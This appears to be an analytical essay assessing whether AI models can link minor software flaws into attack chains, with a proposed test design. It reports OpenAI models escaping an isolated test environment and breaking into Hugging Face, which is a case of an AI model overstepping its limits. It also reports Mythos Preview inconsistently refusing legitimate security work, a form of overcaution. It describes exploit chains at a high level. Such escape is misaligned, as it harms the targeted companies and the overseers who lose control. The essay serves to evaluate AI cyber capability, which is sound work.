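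Antani told reporters that well-placed decoys, with a quick response, could make AI attackers "completely obsolete", though he also said that a capable attacker might recognise the deception. Horizon3 sells a service that uses AI to attack its customers' networks and find weaknesses, so it benefits when companies worry about AI attackers and believe that the right preparation will stop them. The comparison with people depends on whether both groups attacked the same network under the same instructions, which The Straits Times does not report. If the human hackers expected decoys and the models had no warning, part of the gap would be due to the instructions rather than the models' judgement.

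## What attack chains found in real software show

A working attack chain in real software shows that a model can connect mistakes nobody planted, whereas a cyber range has a route built into it. The clearest public example comes from OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mythos Preview found a fault in it that had gone unnoticed for 27 years, and the developers have since fixed it.

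### Two mistakes in OpenBSD

When one computer sends data to another, the receiver reports which stretches of the data have arrived. OpenBSD checked that each reported stretch ended at a plausible point, but did not check where it started. Carlini and colleagues say this omission is typically harmless, because a start that is too early usually has the same effect as a correct one.

The other mistake was in the code that updates OpenBSD's list of missing data. One path through that code crashes the machine, but it runs only if a single number meets two requirements at once, which no number in the normal range can do. An attacker could not reach this path without using another flaw.

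The missing check lets through numbers outside the normal range, and for some of these OpenBSD wrongly treats both requirements as satisfied. The faulty path then runs, which lets an attacker crash the machine repeatedly over a network. The missing check's gain is an abnormal number in the later code, which meets the faulty path's precondition.

The missing check does no damage by itself, and the faulty path can be reached only because the check is missing, so the case fits the claim about minor flaws well. But the attacker can only crash the machine, not take it over. The link is also easier to notice than one between distant parts of a program, because both mistakes are in the code that handles one kind of message, and a model reading that code encounters both. Carlini and colleagues treat the pair as a single vulnerability, so anyone counting chains from a catalogue of flaws would miss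 it.

It is also uncertain how much of this required a new model. Fortune reported in April that researchers at the security company AISLE had found that openly available models could detect bugs from Anthropic's announcement. The researchers gave the models the relevant code, so the models did not have to search for it. Mythos Preview's advantage may therefore lie partly in searching a whole operating system, and less in recognising a fault in code it has been given.

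### Linux chains and failed remote attacks

Carlini and colleagues reported nearly a dozen Linux kernel chains, which join flaws that are more clearly separate. In one chain, the first flaw revealed where the kernel keeps its data, the second exposed an important record, and the third allowed a write to memory that the kernel had already released. Mythos Preview arranged the memory so that this write changed something useful, which gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

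A chain can also use something the kernel does on purpose. In another case, the kernel revealed one of its addresses to ordinary programs, and the model recognised that this defeated address randomisation. Carlini and colleagues class this as a logic flaw, but the kernel was working as designed, like the FreePBX scheduler.

In all of these Linux chains, the attacker starts with an account on the machine. The kernel's layers of defence stopped Mythos Preview from exploiting any flaw over a network, but this failure may be weak evidence of how well it can link flaws. Someone with an account can ask the kernel to do far more than an outsider can, and so probably has more flaws and features to choose from to complete a chain. The model may have failed because no suitable flaw or feature existed, or because it overlooked one.

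Mythos Preview also failed to build a working exploit for a flaw it found in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps customers apart when they share one computer in a data centre. The flaw let a program inside one virtual machine write to the host computer's memory. Carlini and colleagues thought the flaw could conceivably serve as part of a chain.

A remote attack did succeed on FreeBSD, another operating system. It depended on one very serious flaw that lets an outsider take full control of a file server. The attacker must first know two facts about the machine. Mythos Preview found that another function of the server reveals enough about both to anyone who queries it. The model did link two weaknesses, but only the disclosure was minor. An independent company had earlier shown that Opus 4.6 could exploit the same flaw with human guidance, whereas Mythos Preview needed none.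 This is a rare comparison of two models on the same real flaw, though different people ran the tests.

### How much people contributed

In each of several browsers, Mythos Preview found ways to read and write memory and combined them without help. Anthropic's researchers then worked with the model to make the attacks more serious. One attack then let a website read another site's data. They added a browser sandbox escape and an operating system flaw to another, which let an attacker write to the system's kernel when a victim visited a web page.

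Carlini and colleagues don't say who proposed the later links, which did most of the harm. They also credit the model with a browser exploit that chained four flaws to escape two layers of sandboxing, but don't make clear whether this was one of the attacks that people helped extend.

*I Let Claude Opus Write a Chrome Exploit*, from the security company Hacktron, is unusual because it measures how much a person helped the model. A Hacktron researcher asked Claude Opus to attack an outdated copy of Chrome inside the chat program Discord. Two flaws were enough because Discord's main window had no sandbox. The work took a week, 2.3 billion tokens, $2,283 in fees and about 20 hours of the researcher's time. The researcher did not teach the model any attack techniques, but noticed when it was repeating itself and ended unproductive sessions. Attacks on similar programs with a sandbox would have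 needed a third flaw, and the researcher ran out of patience before trying such an attack.

Telling a model that it has hit a dead end is different from helping it link flaws. If next year's model notices its own dead ends, it will complete more chains without being any better at seeing which flaws fit together. But a person who tells a model to look for a way out of the sandbox has supplied part of the plan. Counting the hours of supervision would not separate these two kinds of help, so a tester would need to publish what the person told the model.

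A harness can also supply the plan. *From AI Agents to RCE* (Lair, 2026) describes a system built at the French security company Quarkslab that has a separate stage for chaining flaws. The system found flaws in FreeRDP, a program for controlling a computer remotely, that could together let an attacker run code on another machine. Lair gives more credit to the system than to the model, and a human researcher guided the process and checked the findings.

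### Five attacks by an unreleased model

Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026), published on 27 October, presents five attack chains from several months of work with an unreleased research model. Press accounts of the individual attacks show that only some of them combined separate flaws:

| Target | What the attack used | What the attacker gained |
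|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Four flaws | Control of a program outside the browser's sandbox |
| Safari | Several flaws | Data belonging to other websites |
| Android | Three flaws and physical possession of a locked phone | Photos and other personal data |
| Windows | One flaw | The ability to crash a server remotely |
| Linux | One flaw used twice, by one account | Full control of a server remotely |

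The strongest evidence of linking comes from an attack chain against Chrome. Mynavi News' *Anthropicの未公開AI、複数の脆弱性を組み合わせた攻撃コードを開発* (2026) explains what each of the four flaws contributed. The first corrupted memory in V8, and the second got past V8's own sandbox and gave control of the process that draws web pages. The third revealed the memory layout of a more privileged browser process. The fourth, in a login feature, let the attacker run code in that process, outside the browser's sandbox.

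The last two flaws form the same kind of pair as in the address-randomisation example, and they are in different parts of a very large program. IlSoftware.it's *Anthropic Claude trova e concatena exploit reali contro Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows* reports that the model looked for further weaknesses after the first flaw proved insufficient, which would mean it was searching for flaws that could fill a particular role. However, it may have had many to choose from. According to Kumari, the 62 Chrome flaws that Anthropic reported include 21 that could give control of the page-drawing process and 13 that could escape the sandbox. That makes 273 possible pairs (21 × 13), although many might not work together. With so many flaws available, an improvement in finding them could by itself make a complete chain much more likely.

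The Linux attack appears to mark progress since April, when Mythos Preview failed to exploit any remote Linux flaw, but both the model and the flaw were different. The October flaw affects only servers that accept a less common type of connection. Clubic's *L’IA d’Anthropic a percé les défenses de Linux, Chrome et Safari* notes that a failed attempt does not crash the server, so the attacker can keep trying. In Anthropic's demonstration, finding the memory layout took 48 minutes and running commands took another five. Mythos Preview might also have succeeded against a flaw that allows repeated attempts, and testing it on this one would show whether it could.

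It is also unclear whether the Linux attack links separate flaws. Punto Informatico's *Claude ha hackerato Chrome, Safari e Android in pochi secondi* reports that the model used the same flaw twice, first to learn the layout and then to take control. Kumari writes that the flaw could be combined with other weaknesses. If Punto Informatico is right, the model got two exploit primitives from one flaw, much as in Cloudflare's example.

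Outsiders have confirmed parts of Anthropic's account. IlSoftware.it found that Google's notes for Chrome 156, released on 20 October, credit Anthropic researchers "assisted by Claude" with finding several flaws. This supports the claims that the flaws were real and that a model helped find them, but not that the model assembled the chain. Mynavi News reports that The Hacker News, a security news site, could not find the Android fix in public records. Punto Informatico notes that Anthropic claims little human intervention without explaining how much its researchers contributed at each stage.

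### Few of the parts were clearly minor

Clubic, Punto Informatico and Root.cz all report that all 62 Chrome flaws were rated high or critical, though all three probably rely on Anthropic's figures. The Windows flaw scored 7.5 (high), according to IT之家's *Claude AI 找漏洞实战*. If the Linux flaw gives an outsider full control without a second flaw, it is not minor either. The Android attack is a better candidate for a chain of minor flaws, because CVSS gives lower scores to flaws that require physical access. However, Kumari gives no ratings for its three parts or for the Safari flaws.

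Google may have rated the Chrome flaws after learning how Anthropic had combined them, and that knowledge could have raised some scores. But it would hardly explain all 62 ratings, since the chain used only four flaws.

The researchers may have discarded minor flaws before anyone tried to combine them, which could explain why none appear. They discarded minor bugs in the April work, and doing the same in October would have removed many of the flaws needed to test the claim.

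Searches that report a wider range of flaws do find minor ones. Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices* (2026) describes a study in which Forescout used Claude models to examine ten pieces of networking software. The company confirmed 66 previously unknown flaws, of which 52% were rated high or critical. The other 32 or so must have had lower ratings or none, so they are the kind of flaw the claim is about. But the study was about finding flaws, so it doesn't show whether a model could combine them into something worse.

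### A five-step attack on a cloud platform

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week test in which AISI staff used several frontier models to attack a working test copy of the institute's own research platform. AISI sells neither models nor security products. The attacker started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to gain more permissions, reach other people's data or steal login details.

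The staff tried three methods. In the first, a coding agent only read the source code. In the second, an agent worked unsupervised in the test copy. In the third, a security researcher directed a model and approved each action. The second and third methods, which used the live system, both uncovered a mistake in how the platform was isolated. An ordinary user could chain five steps to reach other users' work and data without those users doing anything.

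One model found this attack using less than £150 of tokens. AISI's engineers could follow the route but found it unintuitive, and thought a routine review would probably have missed it. This is good evidence that a model can find a chain that experienced people have overlooked in their own system.

AISI calls the five steps "independent" but says in the same sentence that they were chained together, so it probably means five separate techniques. Because AISI doesn't describe the steps individually, outsiders can't check what each one required or how serious it was. AISI calls some of the flaws found during the exercise critical, so the attack may not have consisted only of minor ones.

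In AISI's comparison, every model found something worth fixing, and the most capable ones also chained several flaws together. Cloudflare reported the same pattern in a different kind of system. AISI's result is suggestive, but AISI didn't name the models, say how many attempts each made or give their success rates. It also observed that different models may suit different methods, so some of the differences may come from how the staff used each model.

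The exercise also casts doubt on models' own severity ratings. Reading source code produced the most reports labelled high or critical, but an engineer who knew the platform judged many of those flaws less serious or impossible to exploit. Some were deliberate design choices, and some were already guarded against elsewhere in the code. Anthropic's outside reviewers usually agreed with its model's ratings, but most of the flaws in its April account were memory errors, which a tool can confirm by running the program. AISI's agent was judging source code alone. A model's own ratings are therefore not reliable evidence that a chain contains only minor flaws.

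AISI's platform also had real monitoring, which The Last Ones lacked. A basic commercial alarm system missed everything the autonomous agent did. A more advanced one detected some of its aggressive behaviour, including repeated attempts to use login details.

### Why successes alone do not give a rate

One verified chain is enough to refute the view that models cannot link flaws. A success rate also requires the number of attempts, which accounts of real attacks rarely include. Suppose each attempt has the same probability *p* of producing a chain, regardless of what happens in the others. The probability that *n* attempts produce at least one is

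1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of finding a chain, a company that makes 100 attempts has about a 10% chance of finding at least one. With 1,000 attempts the chance is 63%, and with 5,000 it is over 99%. A company could therefore have nothing to announce one year and a striking example the next, only because it searched more.

The cost of a successful run can be far lower than the cost of the whole search. In the OpenBSD search, the run that found the fault cost under $50, but Anthropic made a thousand runs at a total cost of nearly $20,000, though these also produced several dozen other findings. Carlini and colleagues warn that the $50 figure makes sense only in hindsight. AISI's £150 figure needs the same caution, although its whole project cost under £1,000 in tokens, which limits how much failed attempts could have added. Neither total includes staff time.

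Authors also choose which successes to describe. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* describes "a barrage of hair-raising anecdotes" accompanying Anthropic's April announcement. Carlini and colleagues gave detailed accounts of two exploits for known Linux flaws, which they picked because they thought these best demonstrated the model's abilities. Among previously unknown flaws, they could discuss only those that developers had fixed, which they describe as the simplest. The published cases may therefore overstate how often the model succeeds but understate the hardest things it can do.

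Anthropic did count failures in some of its tests on real software. The two documented Linux exploits came from an experiment in which Mythos Preview chose 40 promising flaws from a list of 100 and tried to build an exploit around each, using other flaws when needed. More than half of these attempts succeeded, but that rate combines exploits that needed one flaw with exploits that needed several.

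In a larger test, Anthropic compared models by running each one once on roughly 7,000 entry points into about a thousand open-source projects and grading the worst crash it produced on five tiers. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each reached the third tier once and went no higher. Mythos Preview reached the fifth tier, full control over what the program does next, on ten targets, or about one run in 700. This is a clear improvement, but the grades measure how serious a crash is, not whether the model linked flaws to cause it.

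Forescout also checked how many flaws its system missed. Of 82 known flaws, the system had rediscovered 33, or 40%, according to Help Net Security. None of the accounts of real chains includes a similar check against known chains.

### What attackers have used

Models that were supposed to be confined to tests have also attacked real systems. In July 2026, OpenAI models that had escaped an isolated test environment broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) mentions the escape. On deliberate attacks, *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck traced 1,061 flaws from the first half of 2026 to discovery with AI assistance and found confirmed attacks on 14 of them. That is 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general. Project Glasswing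 had produced more than 23,000 findings, which led to 126 published entries and one confirmed attack.

These figures help correct the idea that every flaw an AI finds will soon lead to an attack, but they do not measure chaining. VulnCheck counted individual flaws, so its total of 14 includes a flaw whether an attacker used it alone or as part of a chain. A catalogue of flaws also omits intended features, which can be parts of chains too.

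The count also depends on who found a flaw, not on who or what exploited it. If an attacker asked a model to link three old flaws that people had discovered, none of them would be among the 1,061. A defender's model might find a dangerous chain that never leads to an attack because the developer fixes one of its flaws in time. Some of the 1,061 flaws had been public for only a short time. For half of the flaws that attackers do use, the first confirmed attack comes within 80 days of publication, so later attacks could still raise the total.

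## Checking for memorised answers, better tooling and early stopping

Newer models have completed chains that older ones left unfinished, both on benchmarks and in real software. They may be better at linking flaws, but they may also have been trained on the answers, run in a better harness, or continued where older models refused or stopped early. Testers can check for each of these other explanations because it predicts results that better linking does not.

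### Memorised answers

Contamination can produce a false trend, because developers train newer models on more recent text. Suppose a benchmark contains 100 known attack chains, of which 20 had been explained online by the time the older model's training data ended, and 60 by the time the newer model's training data ended. Suppose also that each model completes 90% of the chains explained in its training data and 30% of the others. The older model would score 42% and the newer one 66%, although the newer model is no better at working out an unfamiliar chain. Both would score 30% on chains published after both models' training data ended.

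Carlini and colleagues turned from benchmarks to zero-days partly to rule out memorised answers. They argue that a model cannot have remembered a flaw nobody knew about, because the flaw was not in its training data. This holds for most flaws, though a model may have read about the same mistake in a similar program. It also holds for chains of zero-days, because nobody could have published a chain of unknown flaws.

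The argument does not cover the technique for combining flaws. Attackers have long used one flaw that reveals memory addresses to aim a second flaw that writes to memory, and a model that has read about many such attacks may look for the same pair in a new program. Carlini and colleagues accept that the building blocks of Mythos Preview's attacks were well known, but point out that most human attackers also reuse known methods.

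A model that remembers a technique still has to recognise that two flaws in a particular program fit it, so remembering the technique is no reason to dismiss the chain. But a model could become much better at familiar kinds of chain without improving at unfamiliar ones. Testing for this requires chains that follow no common pattern, such as those that depend on an unusual feature of one program.

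Anthropic's trial on N-days is more exposed to contamination. Mythos Preview's list contained 100 known Linux flaws, all filed in 2024 or 2025. The model picked 40 and exploited more than half of those without human help after the first instruction. That is at least 21 of the 100, but the success rate of over half applies only to flaws the model chose itself.

Many of these flaws, along with explanations of how to exploit them, could have been in the training data. Carlini and colleagues disclose in a footnote that the model sometimes referred to published walkthroughs when asked to exploit a set of known Linux flaws. It may have relied on others without mentioning them. They doubt that memory explains the results, because the model wrote equally sophisticated exploits for zero-days. Those exploits show that the model can reach this level without having read the answer, but remembered answers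 could still have raised its success rate. Comparing its success rates on flaws with and without published exploits would show by how much.

### Tests on flaws newer than the training data

SCONE-bench, which Anthropic helped to develop, avoids the problem of memorised answers by using recent attacks. It tests whether a model can find and exploit flaws in smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and move money. Cheng and colleagues ran an updated version with 12 attacks reported after 1 January 2026, by which time every tested model's training data had ended. Each model had eight tries at each contract in a simulation. Mythos Preview was the only one to exploit all 12, and it took a simulated $35 million, $15 million more than the next-best model.

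Memorised answers are an unlikely explanation for that result, but it is weak evidence about linking flaws. The model had to find each flaw as well as exploit it, and Cheng and colleagues do not say how many contracts required more than one flaw. The paper introducing EVMBench, another smart-contract benchmark, concluded that the main obstacle was finding flaws rather than building the transactions that exploit them, but *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) disputes this. Mythos Preview's lead on SCONE-bench could be partly due to being better at finding flaws, but the results do not show how much. The dollar totals are also a poor measure of skill, because with only 12 contracts a single valuable one can decide the ranking.

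Results from a larger benchmark suggest that public answers do not make such tasks easy. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on blockchain attacks, using 541 real incidents from the same public list that SCONE-bench uses. (The "chain" in the name refers to blockchains, not attack chains.) The best system scored 43.7% on exploitation. Most of the incidents presumably predate 2026, so a model that could repeat what it had read should have done better.

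Lee and Brumley looked for signs of memorised exploits in ExploitBench. The agents they observed seemed to recall general methods for each type of flaw and then work from the patch, instead of reproducing a published exploit. Lee and Brumley do not claim to have ruled out memorisation in every run. They instruct the model to ignore anything it recalls about the flaw, but nobody can enforce that.

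In ExploitGym, Wang, Schiller and colleagues blocked most internet access, which stops an agent from looking up an answer but not from remembering one. The lack of a widely available exploit for many of the benchmark's flaws gives better protection against memorised answers. In one run with the main defences off, GPT-5.4 built a working exploit from a V8 flaw first reported in October 2025, after the model's training data ended. It had to derive several primitives from that flaw and combine them, so at least some of this skill does not depend on having seen the answer. OpenAI's newer set of V8 flaws, all from June to August 2026, applies the same date control to many flaws at once.

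### Better tooling

If better harnesses explain the trend, an older model should catch up with a newer one when both use the newer harness. Lee and Brumley partly tested this in ExploitBench by running GPT-5.5 in both their standard harness and Codex. In Codex, the model built primitives inside V8's sandbox for 20 flaws instead of 13, at about a fifth of the cost per run. But it still ran code of its choice for only one flaw, compared with 18 for Mythos Preview in the standard harness. So Codex helped GPT-5.5 build primitives but hardly helped it combine them into a complete attack.

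ExploitGym cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the harness, because each model ran in the harness its developer recommends or, for GLM-5.1, in Claude Code.

Cloudflare found that models reason better when one agent checks whether the code contains a flaw and another checks whether an attacker can reach that flaw from outside. Reaching a flaw is a precondition for using it, so this division resembles ChainAgent's step of writing out preconditions and gains. ChainAgent's link recall collapsed without that step. When Cloudflare's agents confirm a flaw in shared code, the harness starts an agent for each repository that uses the code, to check whether an attacker's data can reach the flaw. Each route they find becomes a new search task. The harness therefore directs the model to places where one flaw might make another useful, so the model does not have to identify those places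 itself.

Cloudflare also explains why a general coding agent may miss links between flaws. In a repository of a hundred thousand lines, one session usefully covers about a tenth of a percent before the model's context window fills up. The agent then has to summarise its earlier work and may lose findings. It cannot link two flaws if it never has both in its context at once, however well it reasons. Cloudflare published no before-and-after figures for these changes, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

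A harness can also cause flaws to be missed. Forescout used RAPTOR, an open-source harness for security research, to examine OpenNDS, the software behind many Wi-Fi login pages. RAPTOR raised 72 alerts and discarded all but six. Another agent checked those six on a running copy of the software, and two proved to be real and previously unknown flaws. But RAPTOR missed a flaw that Claude Opus 4.6 had found from a simple instruction, because its scanning tools cannot trace complex flows of data between parts written in different programming languages. Forescout then added rules to a similar workflow and found another flaw that crossed the same boundary. Attack chains often cross such boundaries, so a harness could find more flaws overall and still miss the links between them.

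In Forescout's tests, the pass rate on exploit tasks rose from 7% in 2025 to 50% in 2026, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of better models from that of better tooling. In 2025, a researcher carried out each model's instructions by hand, while in 2026 the models ran as agents and used a terminal themselves. The 2025 figure also covers 50 models, including some sold on criminal forums that performed poorly, while the 2026 figure covers eight that Forescout chose largely for their strength. The pass rate would probably have risen even if no individual model had improved.

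### Smaller models on the same code

If Mythos Preview's advantage lies mainly in the system around it, weaker models should do well when given the right code. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort concludes from his company AISLE's tests of small, openly available models that the lasting advantage in AI security lies in the system, not the model. AISLE competes with Anthropic in finding flaws, so it benefits from this conclusion.

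The OpenBSD flaw is the most relevant case because it links a missing check to a faulty code path. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that GPT-OSS-120b, an open model from OpenAI, reconstructed the whole published chain in a single run and essentially proposed the real fix. This comes close to a direct test of linking, since the model was given the relevant code.

Other models did worse on the same flaw. Qwen3 32B called the code safe, although it had done well on the FreeBSD flaw. In a separate test by Vidoc, a security company, Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs and GPT-5.4 in none. The ability to see this link therefore varies widely between models, and size alone does not explain the variation.

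AISLE's models may also have had too much help. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* objects that they received hints as well as the relevant code, and a hint can reveal the link between flaws. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* counted 18 correct detections out of 18, but also 12 false alarms out of 18. If one function in a thousand contained a flaw, a model with that rate would raise about 666 false alarms for every real flaw. It could confirm a flaw that somebody else had found, but would be little use for searching a whole operating system.

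Running a weaker model for longer can also make up for its weakness. XBOW, which sells automated security testing, compared models including GPT-5.5, Mythos Preview and GLM-5.2 between January and July for its *Mid-Year 2026 AI Model Security Research Report* (2026). It told CyberScoop that cheaper models can now overtake the strongest ones because a tester can afford to run them for longer. This had not worked half a year earlier, when an open model on a long task "would just get lost". *Beyond Success Rate*, a study comparing agents at fixed cost levels, also found that open models given more computing power could approach the best commercial ones on attack challenges.

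XBOW's experience suggests that the benefit of better tooling depends on the model, so a tester can't simply add the two effects together. A harness that supports long runs helps a great deal, but does little if the model loses track of its task. A tester therefore has to run both the old and new models in both the old and new harnesses, because comparing only the old pair with the new pair would hide this dependence.

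Evidence that ordinary models do well in good harnesses is also mostly about finding flaws. Techzine reports that Hadrian, a Dutch security company, used such models in a structured workflow and found hundreds of problems in open-source applications within hours. It does not say whether the workflow linked any of them.

### Giving up too soon

A model may leave a chain of flaws unfinished because it stops too early, even if it could have found the next link. If so, its failed attempts should end with much of the budget unused, and prompting it to continue should close the gap with stronger models.

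ExploitBench tests this with a variant in which the harness sends the model extra messages. These prompt the model to continue if it stops early, and to submit whatever it has if it goes fifty turns without submitting anything. Three-quarters of the way through, another message prompts it to concentrate on the best result still within reach. The table gives the number of flaws, out of 41, for the ordinary variant and then for the one with extra messages.

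| Model | Primitives inside sandbox | Memory outside sandbox | Runs chosen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 35 → 37 | 21 → 27 | 18 → 16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13 → 22 | 2 → 1 | 0 → 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 → 8 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 → 12 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 → 9 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 3 → 3 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 → 3 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

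Stopping early, or failing to submit partial work, explains a good part of GPT-5.5's shortfall in building primitives, but not the shortfall in getting outside the sandbox afterwards. With urging, the six models other than Mythos Preview built primitives inside the sandbox 57 times in total and got outside it twice, almost the same rate as without urging. Mythos Preview got outside for 27 of its 37 flaws. This is fairly good evidence that the other models lacked an ability and not just persistence, although that ability includes writing difficult code as well as seeing how primitives fit together.

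The variant doesn't isolate the effect of persistence. The ordinary instructions already forbid the model to give up. The urged runs also cost more (an average of $67 instead of $51 with GPT-5.5), so extra computing may account for some of the gains. Gemini's decline came with about three times as many connection failures, which ended runs early. Mythos Preview's fall from 18 to 16 is probably chance. Cheng and colleagues count 21 different flaws on which Mythos Preview succeeded in at least one variant, which implies that it succeeded on 13 in both, five only without urging and three only with it.

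Giving up early had a clearer effect in ExploitGym. Claude Opus 4.7 spent an average of 14 minutes of the two hours allowed on each task, while the older Opus 4.6 spent 67 minutes and succeeded about twice as often. Some of the flaws Opus 4.7 gave up on may have been impossible to exploit, so testers should not treat every early stop as a mistake.

When Wang, Schiller and colleagues extended the limit to six hours, however, the older Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, whereas Mythos Preview was still adding successes well after two hours. Failing to make progress with hours left is a different problem from quitting early.

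An agent can also abandon a good plan while still working. In Forescout's harder exploit task, Gemini 3 Pro failed where the older Gemini 2.5 Pro had succeeded with a person's help. Forescout saw models turn to fixing small errors in typed commands and forget the original plan. In 2025 a researcher typed the commands, which may have kept such errors from distracting the model.

### Refusals

A model that refuses a task can get the same score as one that tries and fails to link the flaws. In ExploitGym's main tests, which ran with OpenAI's safety filters off, GPT-5.5 exploited 120 of the assigned flaws. With the default filters on, it exploited none, although its skill was the same. In 88% of cases, the filters blocked it before it had used any tools. Turning off filters does not remove refusals that a model learned in training. Wang, Schiller and colleagues recorded 36 such refusals by GPT-5.4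 and 23 by GLM-5.1 on a set of 898 tasks, too few to explain much of the gap between the models there.

Refusals can matter much more in smaller tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-codex refused both of Forescout's exploit tasks, which an older OpenAI model had completed with a person's help a year earlier. The scores alone would make the newer model look less capable.

Cloudflare found that Mythos Preview, which had no added safeguards, still refused some legitimate work, but inconsistently. It refused to look for flaws in one project and later agreed, although the code had not changed. The same request could get different answers on different runs. In another case, the model confirmed several serious memory flaws and then refused to write a demonstration exploit. A tester who recorded only the outcome would conclude that it could find flaws but not exploit them, which is how Cloudflare described the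 rival models. Cloudflare did not report how often those models refused, so its comparison cannot rule out refusals as the reason they appeared less capable.

A tester can distinguish refusals from missed links by recording why each attempt ended and asking the model to describe the links without writing exploit code. If the model identifies the correct link but declines to use it, the attempt counts as a refusal rather than a missed link.

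### Every rival explanation and its control

The table covers these explanations and the others raised so far. Several may be true of the same result.

| Rival explanation | What it predicts | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Better finding | More completed chains, but no higher link recall | Give every model the same list of parts |
| Better exploit writing | More working attacks, but no more correct links | Score links without requiring exploit code |
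| Small gains at every step | A sharp rise in completed chains from modest gains per step | Measure each step separately |
| Memorised flaws or chains | The gain disappears on new material | Use flaws published after all training data ended |
| Memorised techniques | The gain shrinks on unfamiliar kinds of chain | Include chains that follow no common pattern |
| Better harness | An older model catches up in the newer harness | Run every model in every harness |
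| Larger computing budget | An older model catches up with more tokens | Compare models at several equal budgets |
| More attempts | Successes rise with the number of searches | Report every attempt, including failures |
| Selective reporting | Published cases succeed more often than typical ones | Fix the list of targets before testing |
| Human help | Fewer chains when nobody guides the model | Run unattended, or publish all guidance |
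| Giving up early | Failed attempts leave budget unspent | Add a variant that urges the model to continue |
| Refusals | Failed attempts contain refusals | Test without safeguards and count refusals separately |
| Primitives from one flaw | The "chain" contains only one separate flaw | Count separate flaws, not stages |
| One serious flaw does the work | At least one part rates high or critical alone | Have outsiders score each part before they see the chain |
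| A planted route | Success falls where no route was built in | Include targets without a planted route |
| Unintended shortcuts | Transcripts show steps completed in other ways | Read the transcripts of successful runs |
| Incomplete list of true links | Scores change when someone rechecks the list | Recheck the list with each new model |

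## How to design a test that could prove the claim wrong

Most of these controls fit into a single experiment. Testers build applications that contain known chains of minor flaws and give several generations of models three separate tasks: finding the flaws, linking flaws that the testers supply, and doing both unaided. If newer models are no better at linking the supplied flaws, linking has not improved on these applications, even if newer models complete more attacks unaided.

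### Building new applications

New applications with planted flaws make a better test than existing software, where chains of flaws are scarce and nobody knows how many a search has missed. When Wang and colleagues ran ChainAgent on 30 popular PHP applications, it found flaws in only seven of them. Testers who plant the flaws know every intended link, so they know what a perfect score would be. If the new applications are kept private, they also cannot have been in any model's training data.

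The planted chains should resemble real ones, with published web chains as a rough guide. Most of those have two or three parts, and about one in eight uses an intended feature. Several teams should write the applications, because a model could learn to spot one team's recurring habits.

Models under test should not help write the applications, since they might recognise their own work. Three of the models tested in *MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) had also helped design its attack chains. The benchmark tests whether coding agents will build a flaw into a program when someone splits the job into three harmless-looking requests. Those three models produced flawed programs less often than the others (60.1% against 69.9%), but Steinberg and Gal do not claim that this rules out an unfair advantage.

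### Having outsiders rate each flaw

Security analysts from outside the project should rate every planted flaw before any model is tested on it. Each analyst should receive the flaws one at a time, in random order and mixed with flaws that belong to no chain, so that nobody can guess the attack from its parts.

The testers also need a rule for when analysts disagree about a flaw's severity. Suppose each of five analysts has a 10% chance of wrongly rating a medium flaw as high. Requiring all five to agree would pass only about 21% of genuine chains of three medium flaws (0.9¹⁵), while a majority rule would pass about 97%.

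Requiring every flaw to be minor limits which chains the test can include. Credentials are the most common link in published web chains, but a flaw that reveals an administrator's password to any outsider is usually rated high severity rather than medium. The test would have to use weaker leaks, such as one that exposes an ordinary user's login to someone who already has an account.

### Making sure that every part is necessary

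A chain of minor flaws is a fair test only if the attack needs all of them. Each of Steinberg and Gal's 199 chains consists of three changes to a program, and no single change may contain the whole attack. An automatic checker tries the attack as each change is added. It must report "secure" after the first and second changes, and "vulnerable" only after the third.

This procedure does not check whether the last change would be enough without the others. That matters less when developers make the changes in a fixed order, but planted flaws all exist in the application at once. To test planted flaws, the testers should make one copy of the application for each flaw, with only that flaw repaired. The attack must work on the original and fail on every copy. People should also look for a different attack that needs fewer flaws.

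Many candidates will fail such checks. Steinberg and Gal started with about 400 chains and kept 199. Roughly 45% of the rejections were because the attack did not work reliably when the researchers set up the application again. They also repeated 100 of the checker's "vulnerable" verdicts by hand and found all 100 correct, though the true error rate could still be up to about 4%.

The applications also need decoys, which are pairs of flaws that look as if they connect but don't. The best decoys are nearly identical to real links. In the earlier example of saved files, one version of the application would run files from the folder where the attacker can save them, and the other would not. A model that guesses from the types of flaw will report a link in both versions, unlike one that reads the code carefully.

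### Three conditions

| Condition | What the model receives | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | The source code and a running copy | List the flaws and useful features |
| Linking | The same, plus a list of flaws and features | Identify which parts connect |
| Unaided | The source code, a running copy and a goal | Find the parts, link them and carry out the attack |

The linking condition is the most important because it gives every model the same list. In the ChainAgent study, the harness found between 129 and 137 useful parts with each of three models, but only 52 were common to all three. A test in which each model links its own findings would therefore compare the models on different problems.

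A list of 12 parts has 132 possible ordered pairs. If two of these are true links, a model that picks two pairs at random will get both right about once in 8,600 tries. A list of three parts has only six pairs, so a random guess would get both right once in 15 tries.

The list should describe each flaw and its location without stating its preconditions or what an attacker gains from it. Working these out is part of linking, and ChainAgent identified a far smaller share of links when its harness skipped that step. The testers can also supply a small working program that exploits each flaw. A model that identifies how two flaws connect can then prove the link by running the programs in sequence, even if it is bad at writing exploits.

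A variation on the linking condition can show whether a model looks for parts of a chain because of their role in it. The testers supply every part except one and vary which one they leave out. A model that searches by role should read different code depending on which part is missing. If it searches the same way each time, it is only collecting flaws.

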